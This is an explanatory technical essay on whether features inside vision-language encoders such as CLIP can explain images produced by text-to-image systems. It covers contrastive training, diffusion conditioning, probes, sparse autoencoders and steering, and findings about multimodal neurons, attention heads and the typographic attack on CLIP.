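# Interpreting text-to-image generation through the features of vision-language encoders: what it can and cannot explain

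## How does a text-to-image system use a vision-language encoder?

A text-to-image system produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Most such systems consist of two neural networks. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and a generator uses those vectors to turn random noise into an image. Developers usually reuse an encoder already trained for another project, often one from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together. The standard example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021.

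Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, have found parts of CLIP that respond to things people have names for, such as a colour, an artistic style or a famous person. Many generators produce images from CLIP's vectors, so these parts might help explain the images. Whether they do depends on how the generator is connected to CLIP and on what counts as an explanation.

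### How CLIP learns

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the pair on 400 million captioned images from the internet. They first trained a network to predict the words of each caption, but this was slow, so they switched to the easier task of matching the $N$ images in a batch to their $N$ captions.

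Each network outputs one vector per item, scaled to length 1. Write $u_i$ for the vector of image $i$ and $v_j$ for the vector of caption $j$. Their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is high when the two point the same way. CLIP multiplies it by a learned scale to get a score, $s_{ij} = e^{t}\, u_i \cdot v_j$, and the training minimises

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

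One logarithm measures how well the model picks the right caption for image $i$ from all the captions in the batch, and the other measures how well it picks the right image for caption $i$. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had 32,767 wrong captions. Training produces a shared space in which a picture of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" lie close together.

CLIP's training loss rewards only what helps separate a caption from the others in its batch. A picture of a red cube on a blue cube will rarely share a batch with a caption describing a blue cube on a red cube, so training probably puts little pressure on CLIP to record which cube has which colour.

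CLIP's text encoder outputs two kinds of vector, and the difference between them matters for image generation. The encoder cuts the caption into tokens (words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of about 49,000) and adds a marker at each end. It then runs them through a transformer, a network that repeatedly updates the vector at each position with information from other positions. The output is one vector per token, called a token embedding. To get a single vector for the whole caption, Radford and colleagues take the vector at the end marker and pass it through a final linear map. The result is the pooled embedding, which is $v_j$ in the loss.

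In CLIP's text encoder, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The vector for the second word therefore depends only on the first two words, while the vector for the end marker, which comes last, can depend on the whole caption. On the text side, the training loss uses only the pooled embedding, which is computed from the end marker's vector. Stable Diffusion, the best-known open image generator, mostly receives the final-layer vectors at the other positions, which the loss does not use.

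### From noise to an image

Stable Diffusion grew out of the latent diffusion design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, introduced. A separate network, the autoencoder, compresses each training image into a smaller array $z$, the latent, and can turn a latent back into pixels. The training procedure adds a random amount of noise $\epsilon$ to the latent, and the generator $\epsilon_\theta$ has to predict that noise from the noisy latent $z_t$, the noise level $t$ and the encoder's output $\tau(y)$ for the prompt $y$:

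$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

To make a new image, the system starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes a little of it. The starting noise comes from a random seed, so the same prompt gives a different picture when the seed changes. This limits what any account of the encoder can explain.

Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder jointly with the generator. Stable Diffusion replaced that encoder with CLIP's text encoder and kept its weights frozen (unchanged) while the generator trained. The generator therefore had to adapt to vectors that were not designed for image generation.

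Almost all these systems also use classifier-free guidance, a technique of Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans. During training the developers blank out the prompt for a share of the examples, so that the generator can also predict noise without one. At each step of drawing, the generator makes both predictions and the system extrapolates from one towards the other:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\big]$$

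Here $c$ is the encoder's output for the prompt, $\varnothing$ stands for the blank prompt, and $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s = 1$ the formula reduces to the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Larger values, such as the 7.5 commonly used in Stable Diffusion, amplify the difference the prompt makes. So when a researcher edits the encoder's vectors, the same edit can have a large or small effect on the image depending on $s$.

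### How image positions read the prompt

The generator in Stable Diffusion is a U-Net, a mostly convolutional network that shrinks the latent in stages and then enlarges it again. Rombach and colleagues connected the prompt to it by cross-attention. At layer $i$ let $\varphi_i(z_t)$ be the U-Net's current vectors, one per image position, and let $\tau(y)$ be the token embeddings. Then

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V$$

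$$Q = \varphi_i(z_t)\,W_Q, \qquad K = \tau(y)\,W_K, \qquad V = \tau(y)\,W_V$$

Every image position has a query (a row of $Q$), and every token has a key and a value (a row of $K$ and a row of $V$). The dot product of a query and a key, both vectors of length $d$, gives a match score for that position and token. The softmax turns the scores at each image position into weights that sum to 1, and the position receives the weighted average of the tokens' values. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024), a survey of image generators, describes the weights as a soft alignment between image regions and parts of the prompt. The three matrices $W$ belong to the generator and determine which aspects of a token's embedding reach the image positions. A property that they project away has no effect on the picture, however clearly the encoder represents it.

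Most recent open models have replaced the U-Net with a diffusion transformer (DiT), which cuts the latent into patches and treats each patch as a token. A common version, the multimodal diffusion transformer (MMDiT), has no separate cross-attention step and instead runs attention over text and image tokens in a single sequence. The text vectors therefore change from block to block along with the image vectors, whereas every layer of a U-Net uses the same fixed encoder output. After a few blocks, the text vectors are partly a product of the generator, which makes it harder to tell what the encoder contributed.

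### Two cubes in Stable Diffusion

If the tokenizer keeps each word whole, the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube" becomes nine tokens. The system adds two markers and pads the sequence to 77 positions. In the first version of Stable Diffusion, CLIP's text encoder turns this sequence into 77 vectors of 768 numbers each. The vector for the first "cube" can depend only on "a red cube", while the vector for the second depends on everything up to that point, so it may contain information about red as well as blue.

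For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the latent is a grid of 64 by 64 positions. At each denoising step, the generator computes weights over the 77 vectors for each position. The early steps form the rough layout from near-pure noise, and later steps sharpen edges and surfaces. A position in the upper half that puts most of its weight on the first "cube" will receive whatever information about redness that vector contains. But the formula does not ensure that a position drawing on one "cube" takes its colour from the right colour word. If the picture comes out correctly, either the token vectors already contained the pairing or the generator derived it from the words and their order, and one cannot tell which by looking at the picture.

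### Two cubes in unCLIP

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022, uses CLIP in another way. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, call the design unCLIP, because it runs CLIP's image half backwards. Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its caption and $z$ the CLIP embedding of the image (this $z$ is a pooled vector of 1,024 numbers and has nothing to do with the latents above). Because $x$ fully determines $z$, the probability of an image given a caption equals the joint probability of the image and its embedding, and the chain rule splits that in two:

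$$P(x \mid y) = P(x, z \mid y) = P(x \mid z, y)\,P(z \mid y)$$

One network, the prior, samples an image embedding $z$ given the caption $y$ (the factor $P(z \mid y)$). Another, the decoder, generates an image $x$ given that embedding and the caption (the factor $P(x \mid z, y)$).

With the cube prompt, the prior receives the encoded caption and the caption's pooled CLIP text embedding. The prior is also a diffusion model, but it removes noise from a vector instead of a picture. It produces two candidates for $z$, and the system keeps the one with the higher dot product with the text embedding. This $z$ is a prediction of how CLIP would encode a picture that has not been generated yet. The decoder adds $z$ to the signal for the noise level and also converts it into four extra tokens, which it uses alongside the caption's tokens. It generates a picture at 64 by 64 pixels, and two further models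 enlarge it to 1,024 by 1,024.

Although CLIP places text and images in one space, the prior improved results when Ramesh and colleagues tested small versions of the system. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower. The FID was 7.99 with the prior, 16.55 when the same decoder received the text embedding in place of an image embedding, and 9.16 with a decoder trained on text embeddings from the start. The embeddings of a caption and a matching image are evidently close but not interchangeable, so a finding about CLIP's image encoder may not hold for its text encoder.

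The image embedding $z$ determines much of what the picture will contain. Ramesh and colleagues held $z$ constant for the prompt "A green vase filled with red roses sitting on top of table" and raised the decoder's guidance scale. Lighting and shadows became more realistic, while the content stayed the same. In GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI model that uses only a text encoder, raising the guidance scale made camera angle, colour and size more similar across samples.

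For the two cubes, one CLIP vector of 1,024 numbers has to record which colour belongs to which cube. Otherwise, the decoder can get this information only from the caption, which it also receives through a text encoder inherited from GLIDE. Ramesh and colleagues kept the caption input in the hope that it would supply what CLIP misses about such pairings, but found that it helped little. They give the two-cube prompt as an example of a failure.

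### Which encoders current systems use

CLIP is no longer the only choice of text encoder. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), the successor to the first Stable Diffusion models, added a second text encoder and a U-Net three times as large. In 2022, Google had already built its image generator Imagen on T5, its own model trained only on text, and later open models combined T5 with CLIP. T5 serves as a comparison with vision-language encoders, because whatever a generator does with T5's vectors cannot depend on the encoder having been trained on pictures. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact combinations for two widely used models. Stable Diffusion 3 receives token embeddings from T5 and two CLIP models, along with the pooled embeddings of both CLIP models. FLUX.1, from Black Forest Labs, receives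 token embeddings from T5 but only the pooled embedding from CLIP, so a CLIP feature can reach the image only through that one summary vector.

Since 2025, large general-purpose models have taken over as the encoder. Alibaba's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives three reasons for choosing the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL: its language and visual spaces are already aligned, it remains good at language, and it accepts images, which image editing requires. These reasons explain the design choice but are not test results. NVIDIA lists the encoder at 7 billion parameters and the generator at 20 billion. The encoder's output is the vectors at one of its layers. *Analysis-by-Proxy* (2026) specifies the last of 28 layers for the related editing system Qwen-Image-Edit.

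Some versions of FLUX.2 use a vision-language model as the encoder, and others use a language model. Black Forest Labs (2025) describes FLUX.2 [dev], part of the main November 2025 release, as a 32-billion-parameter model with open weights. Its encoder is a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model from Mistral, according to The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs launches Flux 2 with a new multi-reference feature*. The smaller version in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein]* uses Qwen3, a language model.

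Models from 2026 still use both vision-language models and text-only language models as encoders. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that takes its text vectors from Qwen3-VL and joins them to the image latents in one MMDiT sequence. *Lens* (2026) describes a model that instead uses GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open language model. The paper compares four small versions that differ only in the language encoder, and reports that stronger encoders led to closer prompt-following, faster training and the ability to handle languages absent from the image captions.

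| System | Encoder | Encoder trained on images? | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 (2022) | CLIP text half | yes | U-Net |
| DALL-E 2 (2022) | CLIP image embedding predicted from the prompt, plus a text encoder | CLIP only | U-Net |
| SDXL (2023) | two CLIP text encoders | yes | U-Net |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) | T5 and two CLIP text encoders | CLIP only | DiT |
| FLUX.1 (2024) | T5, plus one pooled CLIP vector | CLIP only | DiT |
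| Qwen-Image (2025) | Qwen2.5-VL | yes | DiT |
| FLUX.2 [dev] (2025) | Mistral vision-language model | yes | DiT |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | Qwen3 | no | DiT |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 (2026) | Qwen3-VL | yes | DiT |
| Lens (2026) | GPT-OSS | no | DiT |

A large vision-language model is built differently from CLIP. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a vision encoder of the SigLIP-2 type (a relative of CLIP), a small network that merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one token, and a language model that processes those tokens together with the words. When the prompt is text only, the vision encoder is not used, and the generator's input comes from the language model. Training images affect that input only through the changes they made to the language model's weights, so results about CLIP's image features may not apply.

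In September 2026, Sun, Liao and colleagues still described a text encoder plus a diffusion decoder as the typical arrangement in *VoT*. They object that it has no readable stage between language and pixels, and propose adding one in which the vision-language model first writes a visual plan in discrete tokens. Some new models drop diffusion from the main generator. Nvidia's Nemotron-Labs-Image, whose weights it released on 25 November 2026, generates visual tokens one after another, as a language model generates words, and a decoder then turns them into a picture (reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网: *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2*, 2026).

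### Features and the tools for studying them

A feature is a unit or a direction in a network's internal vectors that responds to a describable property. Famous examples are CLIP's "multimodal neurons", single units that respond to the photograph, the drawing and the written name of the same thing. Often no single unit matches a property. The candidate feature is then a direction $d$, a vector of length 1, and the dot product $h \cdot d$ measures how strongly the property is present in the internal vector $h$.

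A probe is a simple model that predicts a property from internal vectors. The usual form is $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and the researcher fits $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples. A probe needs someone to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It rewrites each vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

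$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero. The list $f$ has many more entries than $h$, often at least eight times as many, and the penalty $\lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$ (the sum of the entries, times a constant) pushes most of them to zero for any given input. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction and a candidate feature. Researchers interpret each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, but their labels are guesses until somebody tests them. The remainder $h - \hat{h}$ is information that none of the features account for.

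Researchers can also intervene on a model through ablation or steering. Ablation removes something to see what depends on it. A direction $d$ is ablated by $h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$, which leaves the components of $h$ orthogonal to $d$ unchanged. Steering changes the strength of a feature while the model runs, most simply by $h' = h + \alpha d$ for a chosen $\alpha$. To steer unCLIP, Ramesh and colleagues instead take the difference between the text embeddings of two captions, such as "a photo of a landscape in winter" and "a photo of a landscape in fall", and rotate an image's embedding part of the way towards it before decoding.

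### Four things that "explaining" can mean

If an image generated from "a red cube on top of a blue cube" has a red upper cube, someone might claim that a feature of the encoder explains the colour. At its weakest, this claim means that the encoder's vectors contain the information needed to distinguish that prompt from the same one with the colours exchanged. A probe can establish this if it succeeds on colours and objects left out of its training. It also needs to be compared with a probe given only word identities and positions, because a flexible enough probe could work out the pairing from word order, and its success would then be little evidence about the encoder.

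An embedding can contain linguistic structure without the image model using it, as Spingarn and colleagues point out. To test whether the generator uses a piece of information, researchers can remove it from the embedding, leave the rest intact, and compare images made from the same starting noise, since a new seed would change the picture anyway. However, the edited vector may be unlike anything the generator was trained on, in which case a ruined image shows only that the vector was strange. Spingarn and colleagues address this by replacing each token's vector with its average over unrelated sentences, which removes the context but still gives the generator a familiar kind of input. Redundancy also complicates the test. Stable Diffusion 3, for example, has three encoders, and information deleted from one may survive in another.

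Control is the claim that changing the feature changes the image in the intended way. Testing it requires steering at several strengths, checking that the rest of the scene stays the same, and comparing the results with those from random directions of equal size, because steering strongly enough in almost any direction alters the image. Steering should also be compared with rewriting the prompt, since a feature that achieves less than changing a word is of little practical interest. Evidence of control does not show that the system uses the feature when it responds to ordinary prompts, because strong steering may produce red cubes through a process that ordinary prompts never trigger.

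The most demanding claim, in practice, is prediction: that from the encoder's features one can forecast what the system will draw for new prompts, before it draws anything. Here the random seed sets a ceiling. Let $g$ be 1 if the upper cube is red and 0 otherwise, and let $c$ be the encoder's output. Over many prompts and seeds, the variation in $g$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(g) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[g \mid c]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(g \mid c)\big]$$

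Encoder features can in principle account for all the variation in images from prompt to prompt, but for none of the variation between seeds when the prompt is fixed. If a prompt yields a red upper cube with 70 seeds out of 100, the best possible forecast from the encoder is a 70 per cent chance of one. A fair test of the features also needs a baseline that predicts from the wording of the prompt, because the prompt fully determines the encoder's output. Even a feature that predicts well may not be a cause. For example, a feature that responds to snow may predict pine trees in the picture although the generator draws them because of another part of the embedding. It would take an ablation to find that out.

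## What features have been found inside vision-language encoders?

Most research on features inside vision-language encoders concerns CLIP, mainly its image encoder. The usual test is zero-shot classification. Researchers put each category name into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", encode the phrase with CLIP's text encoder, and assign an image to the category whose text embedding is closest to the image's embedding. The images often come from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories.

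### Neurons that respond to photographs, drawings and words

In 2005, neuroscientists reported neurons in the human brain that respond to one particular person, such as the actress Halle Berry, whether the patient sees a photograph, a drawing or the written name. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found neurons in CLIP that behave similarly. They worked mainly on a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder and studied its last convolutional layer. For each neuron, they collected the dataset images and the English words, rendered as pictures, that activated it most. They also made synthetic images by adjusting an input to maximize the neuron's activation.

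The first case noticed was the Spider-Man neuron in CLIP's image encoder. It responds to photographs of spiders and of people in the costume, to comic-book drawings and spider-themed icons, and to a picture of the word "spider". By contrast, a face neuron in Inception v1, an older image classifier, responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text. All the evidence for the Spider-Man neuron comes from images, including the picture of the word, and no text went through CLIP's text encoder.

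Goh and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from the layer and judged 76 per cent of them interpretable (95 per cent confidence interval 64 to 88). Another 18 per cent were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things, and the researchers could not make sense of the remaining 6 per cent. Some neurons responded to art styles, regions of the world, emotions or the number of objects. One neuron responded to the colour yellow and also to pictures of the words "banana" and "lemon".

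To check such labels, the team examined a few neurons more closely. For a Donald Trump neuron, they labelled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. Of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations, more than 90 per cent were related to Trump. Images of associates such as Mike Pence activated it more weakly. This measures how often strongly activating images are related to Trump but, as the team pointed out, not how often pictures of Trump activate the neuron strongly.

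Many concepts have no neuron of their own. Most people whom CLIP recognises correspond to a combination of neurons. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, CLIP can often tell that a photo was taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron and no neat combination of "California" and "city". They suspected that the information lies along a direction or in some more complicated shape. A search for individual neurons can therefore miss concepts that CLIP represents.

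### The typographic attack

If the same neuron responds to an object and to its name, writing the name on something else might change how CLIP classifies it. Goh and colleagues tested this by writing words on ordinary pictures, which they called a typographic attack. CLIP's top label for a photo of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", with a probability of 17.5 per cent. When the word "pizza" was overlaid eight times, the top label became "pizza", at 83.7 per cent. Handwritten labels on real objects often changed the classification too.

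To measure the success rate, the team placed text at the same eight positions on 1,000 ImageNet images and classified them with a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features. Without the text, the classifier labelled 74.2 per cent of the images correctly. Adding the word "trash" changed the label to "waste container" for 95.4 per cent of the images, "shark" changed it to "great white shark" for 62.2 per cent, "meow" changed it to "Siamese cat" for 46.5 per cent, and three dollar signs changed it to "piggy bank" for 36.4 per cent. The text changed only about 7 or 8 per cent of the pixels.

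The researchers found some of these attacks by looking at neurons. One neuron, for instance, responds both to piggy banks and to words and symbols for money. "Trash", "meow" and the dollar signs do not name the category they produce, so knowing the features helped predict new errors. This is fairly strong evidence that the labels mean something. But the researchers found "shark", "pizza" and "iPod" by trying short category names. And since the attack changes the picture, it changes the input to the whole encoder and does not isolate what any one neuron contributes.

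### Describing attention heads in words

Later CLIP models mostly use a vision transformer as the image encoder. It cuts the image into patches, gives each patch a vector, and adds one more vector, the class token, whose final value summarises the image. Each layer has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention block has several heads that move information between positions in parallel, while the MLP is a small network that processes each position separately. Both add their output to the current vectors instead of replacing them.

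Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used these additions to take the image embedding apart. Let $z_0$ be the initial class token, $a_l$ and $m_l$ what the attention block and the MLP of layer $l$ add to it, and $P$ the final linear map into the space shared with text. Leaving out a normalisation step, which the paper treats separately, the embedding of image $I$ is

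$$M(I) = P z_0 + \sum_{l} P a_l + \sum_{l} P m_l, \qquad P a_l = \sum_{h}\sum_{i} c_{i,l,h}$$

where $c_{i,l,h}$ is the contribution of image position $i$ through head $h$ of layer $l$. Every term is a vector in the shared space, so one can compare it with the embedding of a sentence.

To find out which terms matter, the researchers replaced them with their averages over many images and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Replacing all the MLP terms lowered accuracy by between one and just over three percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing the attention terms in all but the last four layers also had little effect on accuracy. They therefore concentrated on the heads in the last four layers and labelled them with an algorithm called TEXTSPAN. For each head, TEXTSPAN takes the head's contributions for many images and computes their dot products with the embeddings of 3,498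 candidate sentences. It picks the sentence whose dot product varies most from image to image, removes that direction from the data and from the other candidates, and repeats.

The top sentences for some heads share an obvious theme. In the ViT-L model, one head's top sentences include "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph" and "Image with a red color", and another's include "Image with six subjects" and "Image with four people". A third head's theme is single letters. When the researchers kept only the part of each late head's output that 60 sentences could express, and averaged out everything else, accuracy was 72.77 per cent, compared with 75.25 for the intact model. Accuracy was lower when they used common words or random directions instead of sentences.

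The labels still depend on the list of sentences, which ChatGPT wrote. When the researchers noticed a pattern, they asked it for more sentences of that kind, for example about colours. Some heads had no clear theme. The researchers suggest that some of these may have no coherent role, that the list may lack the right sentence, or that some heads may only make sense in combination with others.

The best evidence that the labels are right comes from an ablation. The Waterbirds dataset puts pictures of water birds and land birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, and CLIP often misclassifies the mismatched ones. Gandelsman and colleagues averaged out the heads they had labelled as location heads. In ViT-L, accuracy on the worst group of images rose from 47.7 to 72.9 per cent, compared with 57.7 per cent in the best of five trials with ten random heads. In the larger ViT-H, it rose only from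 37.2 to 43.3 per cent. The location heads therefore affect how CLIP classifies birds, but the size of the effect varies a lot between models.

### What single neurons contribute

The sum above counts only direct contributions. A neuron in an MLP can also matter by changing what later layers receive, and in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) studied one such route, from the neuron through later attention heads to the output. Let $p_i(I)$ be the neuron's activation at position $i$, $w$ the vector it adds there, and $\alpha_i^{l',h}(I)$ the attention weight that the class token gives to position $i$ in head $h$ of a later layer $l'$. The neuron's second-order effect is

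$$\phi(I) = \sum_{l'}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} p_i(I)\,\alpha_i^{l',h}(I)\; P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w$$

where $W_{VO}^{l',h}$ is the fixed matrix by which the head transforms what it reads. The image determines the two numbers in front, and the rest is a constant vector for each head.

Switching a neuron off and measuring the change in output, its total indirect effect, was less informative because other parts of the network often compensate for a missing component. In one layer of a smaller model, accuracy was 52.3 per cent when the neurons' full activations were replaced with their averages, but 29.6 per cent when only their second-order effects were. Each neuron's second-order effect was significant for fewer than 2 per cent of the images, and a single direction in the shared space approximated it well.

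The researchers wrote each neuron's direction as a weighted sum of a few text embeddings and found that many neurons had several unrelated meanings. The words for one neuron included "yacht" and "cabriolet", and its sentences mentioned a stretch limousine and a pinstriped suit. Goh and colleagues found 76 per cent of neurons interpretable, but the two results are not really comparable because the teams studied different architectures and layers and used different methods.

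To test the descriptions, Gandelsman and colleagues looked for words that CLIP's neurons associate with the wrong category. They had a language model describe scenes containing those words and a text-to-image system generate pictures from the descriptions. On average, CLIP classified 22.7 of 100 such pictures of dogs as deer, compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons. For the other four pairs of categories, the average was between 5 and 8. The experiment measured only how CLIP classified the pictures, so it does not show what guides the image generator.

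Splitting the encoder more finely gives somewhat cleaner units. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, paired each neuron in the last convolutional layer of a CLIP ResNet with each head of the attention layer that follows it. One direction per pair preserved the full ImageNet accuracy of 70.7 per cent, while one direction per neuron gave 66.9 per cent. One pair containing a butterfly neuron, for example, responded mainly to clothing with butterflies on it, but many pairs were still polysemantic. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) studies attention heads using only the network's weights, without running any images through it.

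### Sparse autoencoders and steerability

Other researchers have used SAEs to look for directions instead of studying individual neurons. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on every layer of a CLIP vision transformer, turning vectors of 768 numbers into lists of 49,152 candidate features. Typically, 300 to 700 features were active at an image patch. SAEs on the language model GPT-2 averaged 20 to 50 per token, so describing an image patch takes many more features than describing a token.

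The team then measured how well each feature could steer CLIP's output. They encoded a vocabulary of 5,000 words with the text encoder and compared each image's embedding with all of them, which gives a probability $P_i(v)$ for each word $v$ and image $i$. Then they set one feature to a fixed strength at every patch, ran the encoder again, and got new probabilities $\tilde P_i(v)$. The steerability of feature $f$ is the average squared change, summed over the words:

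$$S_f = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}}\sum_{v}\big(\tilde P_i(v) - P_i(v)\big)^2$$

If steering moves all the probability evenly onto $n$ words that had almost none before, $S_f$ is about $1/n$. A feature counted as steerable if $S_f$ was above 0.10, or about ten words or fewer. Steering with a dragon feature moved all the probability to one word. Steering with an "apache" feature spread it over helicopter-related words, such as "aircraft" and "rescue".

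In CLIP's deeper layers, 10 to 15 per cent of features were steerable. In layer 11, the last, 1,322 of the 12,000 features tested were steerable, and about 100 of those concentrated nearly all the probability on one word. The proportion was similar for ordinary neurons, so the advantage of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) lies in its size. A quarter of the neurons in layer 11 gave access to about 50 of the 5,000 words. A quarter of the SAE features, which is 64 times as many candidates, gave access to about 550.

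$S_f$ ignores what words mean, so a feature that splits the probability between "carrot" and "organization" scores as high as one that splits it between two breeds of dog. The researchers also turned each feature up to a strength of 150, where further increases made no difference. They note that this may push the network outside its normal range, and suggest this as one possible reason some features had only diffuse effects. Turning up the features that steered well may also have pushed the network outside that range, so a high $S_f$ does not establish that CLIP relies on a feature for ordinary pictures.

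Joseph and colleagues ablated features that were more active on images with text written on them, setting 495 features, about 1 per cent of the total, to zero. Accuracy on three collections of typographic attacks rose from 66 to 72 per cent, from 63 to 67, and from 54 to 79, while ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points. On Waterbirds, the same approach with a strict criterion for choosing features raised accuracy on the worst group only from 22.4 to 24.6 per cent at best.

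Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, traced the reading of text to particular attention heads. They trained a sparse dictionary with a separate encoder for each head in the last fifth of the network, and looked for heads whose features respond to images with little in common except lettering, or whose activations depend mostly on the patches that contain text. The two criteria largely picked out the same heads. In the selected heads, they stopped the class token from drawing on any image patch. Averaged over five CLIP models, accuracy on one collection of typographic attacks rose from 45.6 to 82.4 per cent, and accuracy on clean images fell from 81.5 to 80.5. A version that switches off a head only when its output is unusually large kept most of the gain and lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points. This is good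 evidence that CLIP reads words and recognises objects through partly separate heads, though some fell in between and were left unclassified.

### Training CLIP to be sparse

SAEs approximate a network that has already been trained. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) instead trains CLIP so that the individual coordinates of its embeddings are interpretable. In ordinary CLIP they need not be, because the training loss depends on dot products, which don't change when all the image and text embeddings are rotated together. Sparse CLIP sets negative coordinates to zero and enlarges the embedding from 768 numbers to 55,296. Without negative numbers, an image and a caption can have a high dot product only if the same coordinates are active in both, which encourages the model to use each coordinate for the same thing in images and text.

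After the model was trained on 2.2 billion captioned images, fewer than 1 per cent of its coordinates were active for a given input. Most coordinates responded to both images and text. A feature could be named after the word that activated it most, out of 98,619 words run through the text encoder. One feature responded to pictures of David Beckham and to his name. Earlier in training, it had responded to goatees and then to the actor Ryan Gosling.

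This multimodality differs from that of the Spider-Man neuron, which responds to words only when they appear in a picture. Features that respond to both images and text inputs may be rare in ordinary CLIP. Qin and colleagues cite 2025 work by Papadimitriou and colleagues, who trained SAEs on the shared space of existing CLIP models and found that most features responded only to images or only to text.

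Sparse CLIP did slightly better on average than a comparable ordinary model on a set of zero-shot classification tests (75.6 against 75.1 per cent), though it has more parameters, which may account for the difference. It did worse at retrieval. Given a caption, it ranked the right image first 43.7 per cent of the time, against 45.5 for the ordinary model, and given an image, it ranked a right caption first 59.9 per cent of the time, against 62.7. The paper suggests that the sparse model may concentrate on the main subject of a picture, while the captions in this test usually mention several. If so, the model would be a poor guide to prompts with two objects. The paper also describes attaching the sparse model to a language model and changing its answers about images, for example from "dog" to "cat", by boosting or suppressing features. The paper does not connect the sparse model to an image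 generator, and it cautions that findings about sparse models do not transfer directly to ordinary CLIP.

### From CLIP's image half to its text half

All these studies score something other than a generated image, and most look at a network that Stable Diffusion does not contain.

| Study | What it examined | What it scored |
|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2021 | neurons in the image encoder | activations, classification |
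| Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023 | heads in the image encoder | classification, image retrieval, outlining objects |
| Gandelsman and colleagues, 2024 | neurons in the image encoder | classification, outlining objects |
| Bu and Gandelsman, 2025 | neuron-head pairs in the image encoder | classification, outlining objects |
| Joseph and colleagues, 2025 | SAE features in the image encoder | word probabilities, classification |
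| Qin and colleagues, 2026 | final embeddings of both encoders | classification, retrieval, a language model's answers |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | heads in the image encoder | classification |

Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder rather than its image encoder. The text encoder has its own weights, so there is no reason to expect a counterpart of the Spider-Man neuron at any particular place in it. Neurons differ even among CLIP's image encoders. Goh and colleagues found an Australia neuron in every model they examined, but a UK neuron only in some.

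Directions in the shared space are a more promising link. Suppose $d$ is a direction that measures how red an image is. A caption's pooled embedding is $Wh$, scaled to length 1, where $h$ is the vector at the end marker and $W$ the text encoder's final linear map. Since

$$(Wh)\cdot d = h \cdot (W^{\top} d),$$

the direction $W^{\top}d$ is a candidate for redness in the text encoder's own vectors. One would first have to check that prompts about red things really do score higher along it. The results of Papadimitriou and colleagues are a reason for doubt, and so is the gap between text and image embeddings that Ramesh and colleagues found with DALL-E 2.

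Even if the direction $W^{\top}d$ works at the end marker, it may mean something else, or nothing, at the other positions Stable Diffusion uses. To explain the generated picture, the direction would also have to be preserved by the generator's key and value matrices, and altering it would have to change the picture.

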